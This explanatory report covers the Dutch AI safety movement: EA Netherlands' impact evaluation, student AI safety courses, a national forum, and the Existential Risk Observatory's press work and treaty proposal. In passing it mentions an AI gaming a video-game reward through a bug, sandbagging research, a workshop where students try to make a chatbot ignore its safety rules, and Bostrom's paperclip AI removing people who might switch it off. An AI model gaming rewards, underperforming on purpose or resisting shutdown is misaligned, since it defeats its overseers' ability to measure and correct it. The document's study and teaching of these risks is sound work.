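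EAN has tried harder than most similar groups to find out whether its programmes change what people do. In *Looking for QuIP evaluation consultants*, it asked for help learning how the programmes influence careers and donations, how much of the change it could attribute to itself, and how long the effects take to appear.

The method it chose, the Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP), is meant to avoid a common problem with such studies, which is that people may well say yes out of politeness when an interviewer from EAN asks whether EAN changed their career. The interviewers came from Bath Social & Development Research and didn't know that they were evaluating EAN. They asked what had changed and why, without prompting people about particular programmes. If an interviewee brings up an EAN course unprompted, that is better evidence that the course helped than if they agree that it did when asked.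 All the interviewees had engaged with EAN over the previous three to four years.

Of the 24 interviewees, 20 linked EAN to a clearer idea of what makes work useful, and 18 linked it to concrete changes in their career or education. Herbert and mariekedev report "strong movement into AI safety" among these changes but give no number. Over half of the interviewees had changed how they donate. A sense of belonging, the introductory course and meeting people in person helped most. Some interviewees felt burdened by the movement's high moral expectations or worried that too many people were competing for its jobs. There was also tension over whether the community should stay small and committed or welcome a broad public.

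The results are encouraging for EAN, but they don't show what share of its members changed careers. EAN's list of possible interviewees consisted of people who had taken part in its programmes, and someone who came to one evening and never returned was less likely to be on it. The sample is also small, so even if the 24 interviewees had been chosen at random, 18 out of 24 would be consistent with a true share between about 55 and 88 per cent.

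It is harder still to know what the interviewees would have done without EAN. Some people join because they are already thinking of changing jobs. The interviews also covered the years when ChatGPT made AI an everyday topic and AI safety organisations everywhere were hiring, so some of the moves into AI safety would have happened anyway. Blinding the interviewers removes one source of bias, but to estimate EAN's effect the firm would also have had to interview similar people who had no contact with EAN.

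EAN's staff have since considered a second round of interviews, with Dutch effective altruists who later did impressive things. These interviews could show which kinds of help successful people remember, but not whether others received the same help without succeeding, so it would be worth interviewing some of the less successful people as well.

### Three careers in AI

The 2026 review also includes six anonymous stories about community members, three of them about AI safety. EA Netherlands says it chose the stories to illustrate a range of paths, not because they are representative. It also has to find such stories because CEA asks it for 12 case studies of successful members each year.

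One story is about a mathematics graduate who turned to AI safety after getting involved with the Dutch community. He took technical training programmes and found an internship through a WhatsApp group connected to EAN's network. He then contributed to a widely used framework for evaluating language models and got a job as a full-time safety researcher. He said he probably wouldn't have made the change without the office and the community, because the Netherlands had so few junior positions.

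A marketing professional first attended one of the rationality workshops and then took the introductory course, where she became interested in AI safety. Within months she helped revive an AI safety group in Amsterdam, which she now co-directs. She has organised courses on technical safety and governance and recruited a team of volunteers.

In the remaining story, a computer science graduate volunteered for a local AI safety group that EAN had incubated. At a national AI safety retreat, she heard a former member of the Dutch community talk about working on AI governance in the European Union. She got into a competitive policy fellowship and then took a research job at a European organisation concerned with future generations.

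These cases show how a course, a retreat and a WhatsApp group can together help someone move into AI safety work. The mathematician's own view that he needed the community is some evidence that it mattered. EAN lists the steps the two women took but doesn't report what they think they would have done otherwise. All three went into research or field-building. The marketing professional had the most obvious skills for a public campaign, but she used them to run courses and build a team of volunteers.

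## What do the university AI safety groups and reading groups do?

Students have set up AI safety groups in Amsterdam, Delft, Groningen, Utrecht, Eindhoven and Tilburg. The groups mainly run a course on AI risk, but they also organise hackathons, talks, lunches and some research. They recruit students of AI, computer science and law. Most of the groups started within or alongside a local effective altruism group.

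Jelle Donders started two of the six, the AI safety groups in Eindhoven and Tilburg. According to Donders's EA Forum profile, Donders also founded the general effective altruism groups in both cities and spent a gap year on community building with a grant from Coefficient Giving. Having the same founder probably explains why the two AI groups describe their purpose in the same words. The Delft group began around the time ChatGPT came out. In spring 2023 Jan Wehner told Delta that it was about four months old, with five student organisers and 20 to 30 active participants.

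| City | Founders or first organisers | Tie to a local EA group | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Leonard Bereska and other doctoral students, 2023 | Loose; the EA group was planning its own AI initiative | Active |
| Delft | Jan Wehner and four other students, around December 2022 | The EA group's team launched it | Probably dormant |
| Groningen | Unclear, 2022 | None known | Active |
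| Utrecht | Members of the student EA group | Grew out of it | Active |
| Eindhoven | Jelle Donders | Began as a team within it | Probably dormant |
| Tilburg | Jelle Donders | Same founder | Unclear |

The three active groups now belong to Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN), a foundation with free courses and local chapters. Its director is Alexander Müller, a master's student in Groningen, where SAIN has its founding chapter. On its *Over ons* ("About us") page, SAIN advertises for paid teams to start chapters in Eindhoven, Delft and The Hague, so the older groups in Eindhoven and Delft are probably not thriving. The EA Forum pages of the Delft AI Safety Initiative, the Eindhoven AI Safety Team and the Tilburg AI Safety Initiative list no upcoming events, but this is weak evidence of inactivity because the AI Safety Initiative Groningen's page lists none either.

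### From sign-up to certificate

AI Safety Fundamentals differs somewhat from city to city, but a student who signs up can expect roughly the same thing everywhere.

The groups recruit through talks and workshops. They drew their largest audience in 2023, when Donders led an online talk and question session with OpenAI researchers. More than 1,500 people attended through the groups in Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven and Groningen, according to *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 2023). Most recruiting events are much smaller. In Utrecht, 62 people came to AI Safety Utrecht's *AISU Safety Research Talk*, where an Anthropic research fellow opened the next round of the group's course. SAIN Utrecht invited beginners to its *AI Safety Workshop* on 1 September 2026, where they would try to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules and then hear about the group's three courses.

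Applicants then join a small discussion group led by a facilitator. Volunteers with little time can leave much of the administration to the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which handles applications and scheduling for local groups and trains their facilitators, according to *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025). Participants in that round met weekly in groups of 5 to 10, for an orientation week and four weeks of discussion. ENAIS reports a completion rate of 54 per cent.

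Longer versions take about two months. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, an American course from spring 2026, lasts eight weeks and follows a typical order. It starts with the basics of machine learning and forecasts of AI progress, then covers how a system can end up with the wrong goals, and later moves on to technical remedies and policy.

One early topic is outer alignment, the problem of giving a system a goal that matches what its designers want. In Delta, Wehner gave the example of an AI that is rewarded for its score in a video game and exploits a bug that yields points instead of learning to play well. Inner alignment can fail even when the designers reward the right thing, because the system may learn a different goal that earned the same reward during training.

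Students read about a problem at home and discuss it when they meet. In Groningen, AISIG (the AI Safety Initiative Groningen) asks for two to four hours of reading a week and two hours of discussion or interactive tutorials. It runs separate groups for technical students and for students with a legal background, who spend more time on governance case studies. The MIT course has no work outside the weekly meeting, which probably makes it easier to finish but leaves less time for difficult papers.

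SAIN Utrecht's *AI Safety Technical Course* has more practical work. Its second week covers linear probes, a simple tool for finding out what information a language model holds internally. A researcher feeds the model many true and false statements and records the list of numbers each one produces inside it. The researcher then looks for a flat boundary that separates the true statements from the false ones, and tests it on new statements. If the boundary still works, the model's internal state contains information about truth that its answers may not reveal, but the probe can't show whether the model uses that information.

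To get a certificate, participants must finish programming exercises and attend this session in person. Others can watch online. The organisers took much of the material from ARENA, a British training programme. Participants celebrate the end of the course at SAIN Utrecht's *Closing Dinner*, where they also hear about SAIN's next projects.

Several courses end with a project. Delft had a "mini project", and the Amsterdam group's plan in the University of Amsterdam's *Local AI Initiatives* includes a final project for the technical course. Students also build things at hackathons. At one in Delft, participants had to design and build tests of whether an AI system was safe enough to deploy.

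The obvious next step after the course is supervised research, and the groups have had to create most of the opportunities for it themselves. The Groningen organisers offered fortnightly meetings from November 2024 in AISIG's *Research & Discussion Groups*, on interpretability, on governance and privacy, and on what neuroscience can contribute to alignment. Each group would have at least one expert or experienced student and could produce anything from a blog post to a publication. Müller now reports four experienced supervisors and papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences. One of the Groningen projects, EU-Agent-Bench, measures how often AI agents break European law.

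### Amsterdam's doctoral students

Leonard Bereska told Stoop that the speed of progress after ChatGPT and an open letter about the danger, signed by some of the university's researchers, had been a "wake-up call" for the doctoral students who started the Amsterdam group in September 2023. Until then, Bereska said, nobody at the university had openly debated AI that could cause irreversible damage, because it sounded too much like science fiction. Bereska thought it "not unlikely" that such systems would exist by 2027.

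Effective altruists had done some of the groundwork. Earlier in 2023, Amsterdam's EA group was running AGI Safety Fundamentals and working with a few doctoral students to get AI safety taught at the university. Twenty people had completed a course in Amsterdam by November, and a group that started in September could hardly have taught them all. Even so, the doctoral students may well have needed the shock of ChatGPT to act.

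In its first months, the group held weekly lunches on AI risk and a panel with professors. The panellists in *Panel Discussion* (2023) included Iris Groen, who studies human vision and computer models of it, and Jakub Tomczak, an expert on generative models. Neither is mainly a safety researcher, so the organisers were taking the subject to established academics rather than people who already agreed with them.

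Bereska also asked lecturers individually whether they could make room for AI safety in their courses, and was surprised by how willing they were. By September 2024 the group had grown from a handful of researchers to 60 students and doctoral students. Bereska had expected researchers to be interested, but found that students were the most concerned. This is a little surprising because Bereska thinks the campus mostly rewards people for making AI more capable, but students have less invested in existing research programmes.

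The group's most ambitious project is its master's students' research on mechanistic interpretability, which Bereska supervised at first and Leon Eshuijs supervises now. The research has had little public output so far. AI Safety Amsterdam's *Research Hub* lists one project, still in progress, and Eshuijs as the only supervisor. Master's students leave after a year or two, often just as they become useful, and a single supervisor can't take on many replacements.

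The organisers leave too. Three new directors, Andreea Ioana Chivu, Julia Belloni and Ana Paula Castillo, have since revived the group. In early 2026 it took applications from people who wanted to participate or lead a discussion group in a technical course and a governance course. Patrik Bartak, who had helped coordinate the Delft group, advises the directors.

The new directors sound more like campaigners than Bereska did. AI Safety Amsterdam quotes Chivu on its website as wanting to spread awareness to as many people as possible. Castillo considers community mobilisation essential and wants to challenge the idea that people can do nothing about where AI is going. But they still mostly offer courses, talks, hackathons and research.

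### Groningen's newsletter and an Amsterdam coffee table

The AI Safety Initiative Groningen went further in addressing the public, with a weekly newsletter. It told LessWrong readers that they would learn nothing new from the newsletter, but asked them to read the articles as if they were new to the subject and to criticise them under Crocker's Rules, an internet convention by which writers ask for blunt comments and promise not to take offence.

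The group introduces the dangers of AI in an order that suits readers who have never worried about them. It begins with fake news, surveillance and the biases that models learn from their data, then moves to AI-designed weapons, unemployment and the loss of a shared sense of what is true. It discusses loss of control last and calls it more speculative. Its example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines an AI that reduces the acidity of the oceans with a chemical reaction that also uses up most of the oxygen in the air.

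The Groningen organisers acknowledge that some experts think extinction gets too much attention and present harms too little, and they say they want to work on both. For a similar reason, they replaced AGI Safety Fundamentals with a course from the Center for AI Safety. The newer course also covers malicious use, accidents and the risk that people become too dependent on AI. Müller reports that more than 100 students have taken part in it over at least nine rounds.

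AISIG does public outreach and says it wants a community of "AI Safety advocates". But its organisers also write that they do not oppose AI, and they don't ask readers to support a particular law or a pause. Their most direct involvement in politics seems to be a project with Westerkwartier, a municipality near the city, for which Müller says they worked on a framework for governing AI. PauseAI, by contrast, has a specific demand and asks people to protest for it.

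AI Spring Amsterdam is an independent reading group that meets over coffee once a week for 60 to 90 minutes. It names six participants, mostly graduates of AI master's programmes. At each meeting, a different member takes 10 to 20 minutes to present a research paper and a companion text that gives context or counterarguments, and the group discusses them. It has no public programme beyond its meetings.

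The group rotates through four themes: safety, landmark papers, the latest methods and a free topic. Most weeks it may not discuss AI risk, which makes it a poor place to recruit for a campaign. It could still be a good place to test the case for worrying about AI, since the members know how the systems work and didn't all come because they accept that case.

### A national forum with no spare hands

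In autumn 2023, the AI safety groups from Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven, Groningen and Utrecht each sent one or two people to a national coordination forum, as did ENAIS and the two campaigns, the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI. Until then, contact among them had been informal and sporadic. They planned to meet regularly for two quarters and see whether it helped.

HenningB and Herbert asked the local organisers how many people had completed AI Safety Fundamentals or attended a hackathon:

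| City | Completed the course | Attended hackathons |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 162 | 74 |

The total of 162 is probably too low because it omits Eindhoven, which also ran the course. It is still impressive for volunteer-run groups that were mostly no more than about a year old. Delft accounts for three quarters of the hackathon participants and had the most course graduates, yet three years later SAIN is looking for people to restart a group there. A national WhatsApp community that began at a 2022 retreat had 115 members.

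The participants had no shortage of interested students. They did have a long list of other problems:

- They disagreed about how their work would reduce the risk, and local groups did not coordinate well or tell each other about opportunities.
- Few academics offered or supported AI safety projects, and students who finished the course found little practical work and hardly any jobs.
- There was too little activism and public awareness, and the media treated catastrophic risk as taboo.
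- The volunteers had too little time to organise things, both locally and nationally.

In their conclusions, HenningB and Herbert reduced these to three main challenges: volunteers' limited time, the gap after the course and the lack of senior mentors. They left out the complaints about activism and the media. The forum then voted on objectives. It wanted a strategy for engaging established academics by the end of March 2024. By the end of June, it wanted to have tried three activities for course graduates, such as a mentorship programme, and to have held a national event with at least 200 people.

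The event may have started out more political. The summary at the top of the same post calls it a national "advocacy event", but the objective mentions only an event and its size. HenningB and Herbert do not explain the difference. It could be a drafting accident, or the student groups, who outnumbered the campaigners, may have preferred something less committal.

The forum planned to form a small working group for each objective, but dropped the idea after the second meeting because nobody had enough time to contribute. The members decided that they would probably just share information and discuss their problems. This was sensible, but they still needed volunteers with enough time to work on the shortage itself.

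### What became of the objectives

The forum seems never to have published any results, and there is no sign that it met its three deadlines. Some of its members did parts of the work separately. The Groningen research groups directly addressed the gap after the course, but they started in November 2024, more than four months late. The Amsterdam mentoring programme was still a plan in September 2024. Bereska had some success with academics, though only at one university. The 2024 EAGx conference in Utrecht was large enough to count as a national event, but it was for effective altruists working on any cause.

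*AIS Netherlands is looking for a founding executive director*, an advertisement from ENAIS and several Dutch organisers, offered a salary of €45,000 to €78,000 for someone to set up a national body. Donders, James Herbert of EA Netherlands and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory signed it. The organisers did not yet have the money and warned that applicants might have to raise it themselves.

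Two national organisations followed. The Dutch Network for AI Safety launched at the *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, an evening event that BlueDot Impact hosted with EA Netherlands. Thirty-seven people signed up. SAIN came from the students. Müller's *About Me* describes pushing for a national organisation while co-directing the Groningen group, which then became SAIN's first chapter.

SAIN's diagnosis, which is close to the forum's, is that the Netherlands has the talent but lacked a path from first interest to a contribution. SAIN offers founding teams paid work, which is a real change because the volunteers of 2023 had identified their own lack of time as a main problem. SAIN also says that the country lacked a single civil society voice on AI safety. This is surprising, since the country has both PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, and it suggests that SAIN's founders don't think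 either speaks for the whole field.

### Where the students went next

Nobody has published a count of the students who moved from these groups into advocacy or research. The 2023 figures stop at the end of the course, so they don't show whether any of the 162 graduates later joined a protest, wrote to a politician or lost interest.

Most of the organisers' own careers lead to research or field-building. Wehner wanted to do research on making AI safer, Bartak now does mainly technical work, and Müller combines research with running SAIN. The Utrecht graduate who helped launch ENAIS had first gone to an alignment workshop in Berkeley. In spring 2023, ENAIS described its founders as researchers and field-builders who wanted to connect Europe's scattered groups, so this graduate probably wasn't the only founder. Teun van der Weij, a Dutch researcher whose forum profile lists the ENAIS announcement,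 has since written papers on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. By November 2023, ENAIS had money for part-time salaries, which was more than most of the Dutch student groups could offer.

According to Foresight Institute's *Jelle Donders*, Donders now tries to get the Dutch government better prepared for advanced AI and is working towards a Dutch AI Security Institute. This work counts as advocacy if it involves lobbying officials, though it is less public than a demonstration outside Microsoft's office.

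These people were committed enough to run a group or start an organisation, and ordinary participants may have chosen differently. But the groups do steer participants towards professional work. The Utrecht workshop was due to include information about further courses, conferences, fellowships and careers in research and policy. The advertisement for AIS Netherlands proposed judging the new body by how many people entered research fellowships, founded projects, changed careers or became policy fellows. It included no measure of press coverage or political pressure, even though Barten, whose own organisation works on public debate, had signed it.

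A student who wanted to campaign could have found PauseAI easily enough through members of the national forum or a friend in the WhatsApp group. If any did, the organisers of their former course had no particular reason to record it.

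## How did the Existential Risk Observatory turn the networks' ideas into press work?

Otto Barten was an engineer and a climate activist before he worked on AI. He studied theoretical physics in Groningen and sustainable energy in Delft, built wind turbines, and started a company that charged electric cars when solar and wind power were plentiful. He was also active in Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that uses civil disobedience.

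Around 2019 Barten attended a lecture in London by Anders Sandberg, a futurist at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandberg thought it quite possible that humanity would die out because of its own technology. Barten told Fleming (2024), in *Ban Advanced Future AI Before It Is Too Late*, that he left shocked at how little people were doing to prevent this, and that the lecture prompted him to start the Observatory. In the podcast interview *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), he also gave a more practical reason. His company needed about ten years to work at scale, and he thought human-level AI might arrive by then and either solve the charging problem easily or wipe out humanity.

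In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Runaway superintelligence"), a feature in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, Van Heezik (2023) reports that Barten and Joep Meindertsma both credit lectures by Bostrom himself. Barten may have heard both Bostrom and Sandberg, but his own accounts name Sandberg, and the feature also calls Barten a student at a time when he had already worked for years. He shares Bostrom's main worry. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, people tell a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it gets rid of them because they might switch it off. Barten calls this danger loss of control, meaning that an AI becomes too powerful for people to stop it from pursuing whatever goal it has. He rejects Bostrom's suggestion that very cheap and destructive technology might require universal surveillance, and would rather regulate chip factories and their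 suppliers.

Barten borrowed a way to rank problems from effective altruism. He cites Toby Ord's estimates that climate change has about a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and AI about one in ten. By those estimates, AI is about a hundred times as likely to cause such a catastrophe, which gives a climate activist who trusts them a strong reason to work on AI instead.

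Barten was also using the rationalists' forum, LessWrong, well before he had an organisation, posting as otto.barten. In December 2019 he looked there for people outside AI to work on its dangers. In October 2020 he asked for comments on research proposals for an application to the Future of Humanity Institute. A month later, two and a half years before PauseAI existed, he asked whether the world should postpone human-level AI until it was safe. In his own accounts he came to the subject through London and the internet, and no Dutch meetup plays a part.

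Barten disagreed with many people in these networks about the remedy. The Dutch student courses spend much of their time on alignment. Barten told Fleming that he had always thought alignment was an extremely dangerous strategy for an AI nobody can control, because people don't agree on their values and philosophers' attempts to write them down are "sketchy at best". He wanted governments to stop companies from building such an AI, and he needed voters' support to achieve that.

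### The argument for telling the public

The Existential Risk Observatory explained its reasoning on the EA Forum in August 2021, three months after its founding. It started from neglectedness, one of the effective altruists' three tests. It argued that existential risk generally gets little attention, and that researchers in the field understandably put research before explaining the subject to outsiders. As far as Barten knew, no organisation specialised in bringing existential risk into public debate, so a small one could make a large difference.

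More awareness would then bring more talented people, more money and more institutes to the problem. People who already knew about the risk would give it higher priority. The field would also become more diverse, which Barten expected to make its response more robust.

Four of these five effects would mainly benefit the existing field, and an effective altruist with no interest in newspapers could have wanted all five. None of the five refers to a law, but by November 2024 Barten was making a more political argument. In a request for donations, he wrote that low public awareness was a major reason why proposals such as SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, did not pass. He said on the podcast that politicians often told him they would like to help but could not sell the issue to their voters.

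The Observatory has measured the first steps in this chain, press articles and survey answers, but it has not published a count of the Dutch researchers, funders or institutes that took up existential risk because of its work.

### Would publicity do harm?

The founding post lists the effects that Barten knew people in the field might fear: panic, depression, passivity, politicisation, and less attention for other important topics. He replied that *The Guardian*, *The Economist* and *The New Yorker* had already written about existential risk, and that the Observatory had looked at reactions on social media and found hardly any of these effects. As precautions, it consulted researchers at leading institutes, imitated the content and style of their press work, and promised to leave out technical details that could help someone cause a disaster.

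This is a reasonable answer on panic, which people tend to show in public, but a weaker one on depression and passivity, since readers who quietly give up don't usually post about it. It also can't settle whether press coverage would politicise the issue, because a successful campaign might give political parties a reason to take sides that a few scattered magazine articles don't.

Later research has addressed some of the fears. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that talk of extinction does not crowd out concern about present problems such as bias. The Observatory's first survey study found that participants who learned about the danger did not become more supportive of military involvement in AI.

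When the Observatory reported its first results, a commenter on the EA Forum explained that effective altruists were also wary of journalists who might misunderstand them or fit their words into a ready-made story. Opinion articles mostly avoid this problem because the campaigner writes the text. Barten added that over 90 per cent of the few dozen mainstream articles he had seen about existential risk didn't have this problem either.

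Barten takes backlash against protest more seriously. On the podcast he suggested that Extinction Rebellion's actions may have pushed some Dutch voters towards populist parties. He held those voters responsible for their own reaction and admired the activists for saying what they believed, but he thought that activists who were nearly certain of a backlash should probably choose another strategy.

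### Two opinion articles and a press officer

In January 2022, more than two months before its deadline, the Observatory announced that it had met its target of increasing the number of Dutch articles on existential risk by 25 per cent. It had added two articles, one in *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and one in the Amsterdam paper *Het Parool*.

In its founding post, the Observatory promised to count articles in major news outlets that mentioned "existential risk" in a relevant context, but its later results cover articles in national print media about existential risk and AI.

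The Existential Risk Observatory explained how others could repeat its press work. It first set up a foundation with a board and a website, then found academics willing to cooperate and hired a freelance press officer with experience in journalism. Together they wrote opinion articles, contacted journalists interested in the subject, and resubmitted any articles that a newspaper refused. An academic from a Dutch university co-signed one of the two articles, which gave it more authority. Barten preferred newspapers to social media because they gave him room for nuance and he did not need to be sensational to get noticed.

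He estimated that the two newspapers had 1.2 million readers, and cited research in which 15 to 20 per cent of people who read an opinion article changed their minds and about half of those changes lasted. Multiplying these figures gives 90,000 to 120,000 lasting converts. The real number must be far lower, because most newspaper readers skip most of the opinion articles.

The skills behind this work came mostly from outside the networks. Of the seven people in the founding post, only the content marketer Pierre Vandenberghe, who also helped organise Rationality - NL, had a biography that mentioned effective altruism or rationality. The treasurer was an entrepreneur, the secretary worked at a large publishing house, and the conference organiser had studied psychology. The two researchers were a social worker interested in how societies change and a mathematician, Ben Bucknall. Bucknall probably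 stayed in the field, since someone of that name later co-wrote a paper on technical AI governance that the Observatory cites in its treaty proposal.

The Observatory used the networks to meet people. In October 2021 it held a two-day online conference with speakers from Harvard, Groningen and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, along with a nuclear weapons activist and the head of a climate organisation. In 2022 it held an "existential risk drink", where effective altruists could talk to journalists and opinion leaders. Barten reported that this worked very well, because a columnist or editor was more likely to take the idea seriously after hearing it from several people. By then the Observatory had placed two more opinion articles, a leading columnist had written about AI and extinction, and another journalist was planning a long piece and a public debate. Barten saw this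 as evidence that a few opinion articles could lead to wider coverage, although he may have heard mainly from journalists who liked the idea.

### From Dutch newspapers to *TIME*

The Observatory started in the Netherlands because Barten had contacts there, but it always meant to repeat the work in other countries. For 2022 it compared six countries on how much they needed more awareness and how well it could operate in them. The Netherlands scored relatively low on need and relatively high on the Observatory's ability to operate there. The United States had a high need because of its AI companies and research funding, and the staff knew its language and media fairly well. The Observatory aimed for three articles in leading media in each of these two countries.

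The breakthrough abroad came after ChatGPT. *TIME* magazine's author page, *Otto Barten*, lists four articles:

| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| 27 February 2023 | Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever |
| 20 July 2023 | An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction |
| 16 May 2024 | How to Hit Pause on AI |
| 15 November 2024 | There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem |

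Barten wrote the first with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the second with Meindertsma of PauseAI. The first title describes a danger, and the second proposes a remedy. A journalist had told Barten that he was more interested in solutions than problems, and Barten found that outsiders took the warning more seriously when it came with a plan. By May 2025, he counted about 40 media items in total.

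The Observatory also organised debates on AI risk, at about $20,000 each. By November 2024 it had held four for members of parliament and journalists from *TIME* and *The Economist*. The speakers included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist and AI-risk campaigner Max Tegmark, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the Observatory's funders. The Observatory timed some debates to fall just before the international AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Korea in 2024, and planned another for Paris. Barten wrote that the events had helped to shape the summits' narratives. He gave no example, and one evening's debate probably made little difference to the agenda, since the British prime minister was already quoting a statement on extinction before the Bletchley summit.

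### Fifty readers at a time

In the same request for donations, Barten reported that 34 to 50 per cent of readers newly connected AI with human extinction after reading one of the Observatory's articles, and that about half of this effect lasted. The figures came from surveys of 50 people per item.

*Paper Summary*, which Barten posted under his forum name, Otto (2023), describes the method used in the first study, by the Observatory's Alexia Georgiadis. Participants first list three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. They then read an article or watch a video about AI risk and answer again. The researchers count someone as more aware if AI is new on the list or has moved up. In ten surveys with 500 American and Dutch participants, awareness rose in 26 to 64 per cent of participants, depending on the article or video, with an average of 40 per cent. Participants'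 average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

The second round, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, covered seven items in April 2023, all with American participants:

| Item | More aware | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
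| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *TIME* (Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *TIME* (Barten and Yampolskiy) | – | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

To its credit, the Observatory published the finding that its own director's article raised test participants' estimates of the chance of extinction as little as any other item did.

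The surveys show that an article can put AI on people's list of extinction risks for at least a few minutes. Only about 7 per cent of participants listed AI before seeing the first study's items, so careless answers alone could hardly explain a shift of 40 per cent. But the surveys don't establish whether readers came to believe in the danger. People who are asked to name three things that could kill everyone, just after reading that AI could, may be repeating the article. A better study would give some participants an article about another risk, such as engineered viruses, and see how many added viruses to their list. If just as many added viruses as added AI, the surveys would mostly be measuring short-term memory.

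A sample of fifty people is also too small for comparing articles. If 34 per cent of the sample respond, the true share could be between about 22 and 48 per cent, and if 50 per cent respond, between about 37 and 63 per cent. The articles with the Observatory's lowest and highest rates could therefore be equally persuasive.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The forecaster Peter Wildeford warned in a comment that Prolific's users are unusually educated and liberal, and that 74 per cent of them had preferred Biden to Trump. They are also paid to read to the end, whereas a *TIME* subscriber may stop at the headline, and one who finishes an article about extinction may well have been worried already.

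The claim that half the effect lasts has the weakest support. Barten wrote in the first study that the Observatory had not investigated how long the effect lasts and took the figure from earlier research. The second study also covered only short-term effects. Barten had already used the figure in January 2022, before the Observatory had run any of these surveys. The figure appears next to the survey results in the request for donations, with no note that it came from earlier research, so a donor could easily think the Observatory had measured it.

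The first question in these surveys is more useful. Participants answer it before reading anything, and it doesn't mention AI, so it shows how many people think of AI unprompted. Otto Barten reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that the share of American participants who mentioned AI was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in December 2025. Barten calls the method rough and doesn't find the 24 per cent very meaningful by itself, because some participants don't take the questions seriously. But the rise is too large and steady to be due to sampling error. ChatGPT and the news about it probably caused most of the increase, and the Observatory can't tell how much it contributed itself. It has no comparable series for the Netherlands, where it began.

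Awareness may not lead to political action, since people can agree with an article in *TIME* and still vote on other issues, such as housing. Barten found that people who knew of the danger often supported strict measures such as a government-imposed pause. So did some who had not listed AI at all, which suggests that lack of awareness may not be the main obstacle. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives.

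### A treaty with a trigger

The Observatory's main political proposal is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Barten presented in *TIME* in November 2024. Countries that signed it would agree to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems if the systems came too close to escaping human control and nobody had shown how to make them safe. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when that point had come.

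Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, worked out the details:

1. The institutes set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, because models that take more computation tend to be more capable and the chips are easy to count.
2. Public auditors test every model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings.
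3. Accredited private firms check the developer's security and management.
4. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the country concerned must make sure that development pauses.
5. Governments verify compliance by tracking chips, requiring cloud companies to report their customers' use, and inspecting data centres.

The paper gives no number for the threshold. The proposals it reviews range from 10^21 operations to the 10^25 suggested by PauseAI, which is 10,000 times as many.

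Barten thinks even sceptics could sign, because if AI never becomes dangerous, the condition is never met and nobody has to pause. This is a clever answer to people who find a pause premature, but if they signed, the audits, reports and inspections would still start straight away.

Knowing when to stop is a harder problem. Barten admits that nobody is likely to know exactly where loss of control begins, and wants a large safety margin. Scholefield and colleagues also acknowledge that tests for dangerous abilities are immature and can't prove that a model is safe. With today's tests, the institutes may therefore be unsure about a model, and two of the paper's rules could then lead to opposite decisions. The first requires developers to convince the institutes that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which implies stopping in case of doubt. The second requires a pause if the institutes determine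 that the risk is unacceptable, which implies that development can continue while they are unsure.

Barten also differs with some of his allies over the treaty. He supports PauseAI's campaign for an immediate pause and sits on its board. Yet he said on the podcast that if he were king of the Netherlands and could stop AI development, he would still find it hard to do so, because the systems of 2025 were probably not dangerous enough and the economic cost would be high. He added that PauseAI did not really agree with him about the treaty's condition.

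Barten told Fleming that it might be too early for a treaty while so few people had heard of the danger. By 2025 he also thought relations between the United States and China, the two countries most needed for such a treaty, were getting worse. In May 2025 he still argued in the *South China Morning Post* that their trade talks should prepare the ground for a treaty.

The Observatory's newest projects are about when AI becomes too dangerous. In January 2026, according to Otto Barten's posts on the EA Forum, the Observatory and PauseAI released TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how close AI systems are to being able to take over. The Observatory has also started a project with MIT FutureTech, a research group, and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter for a pause. The project, which Barten calls "Solving the Right Problem" on LessWrong, aims to get researchers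 to agree on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Many researchers already accept that it could, but a safety institute would need to know which abilities to test for before it could tell anyone to stop.

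## How much did PauseAI and other protest campaigns owe to these networks?

Joep Meindertsma was running a software company called Ontola when he founded PauseAI in Utrecht in spring 2023. He put the job on hold, opened a group on the chat platform Discord and, on 23 May, took a handful of people to Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. He seems to have become interested in AI risk mostly on his own, through reading and lectures, but someone from the Observatory joined him almost immediately.

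### Seven years of reading

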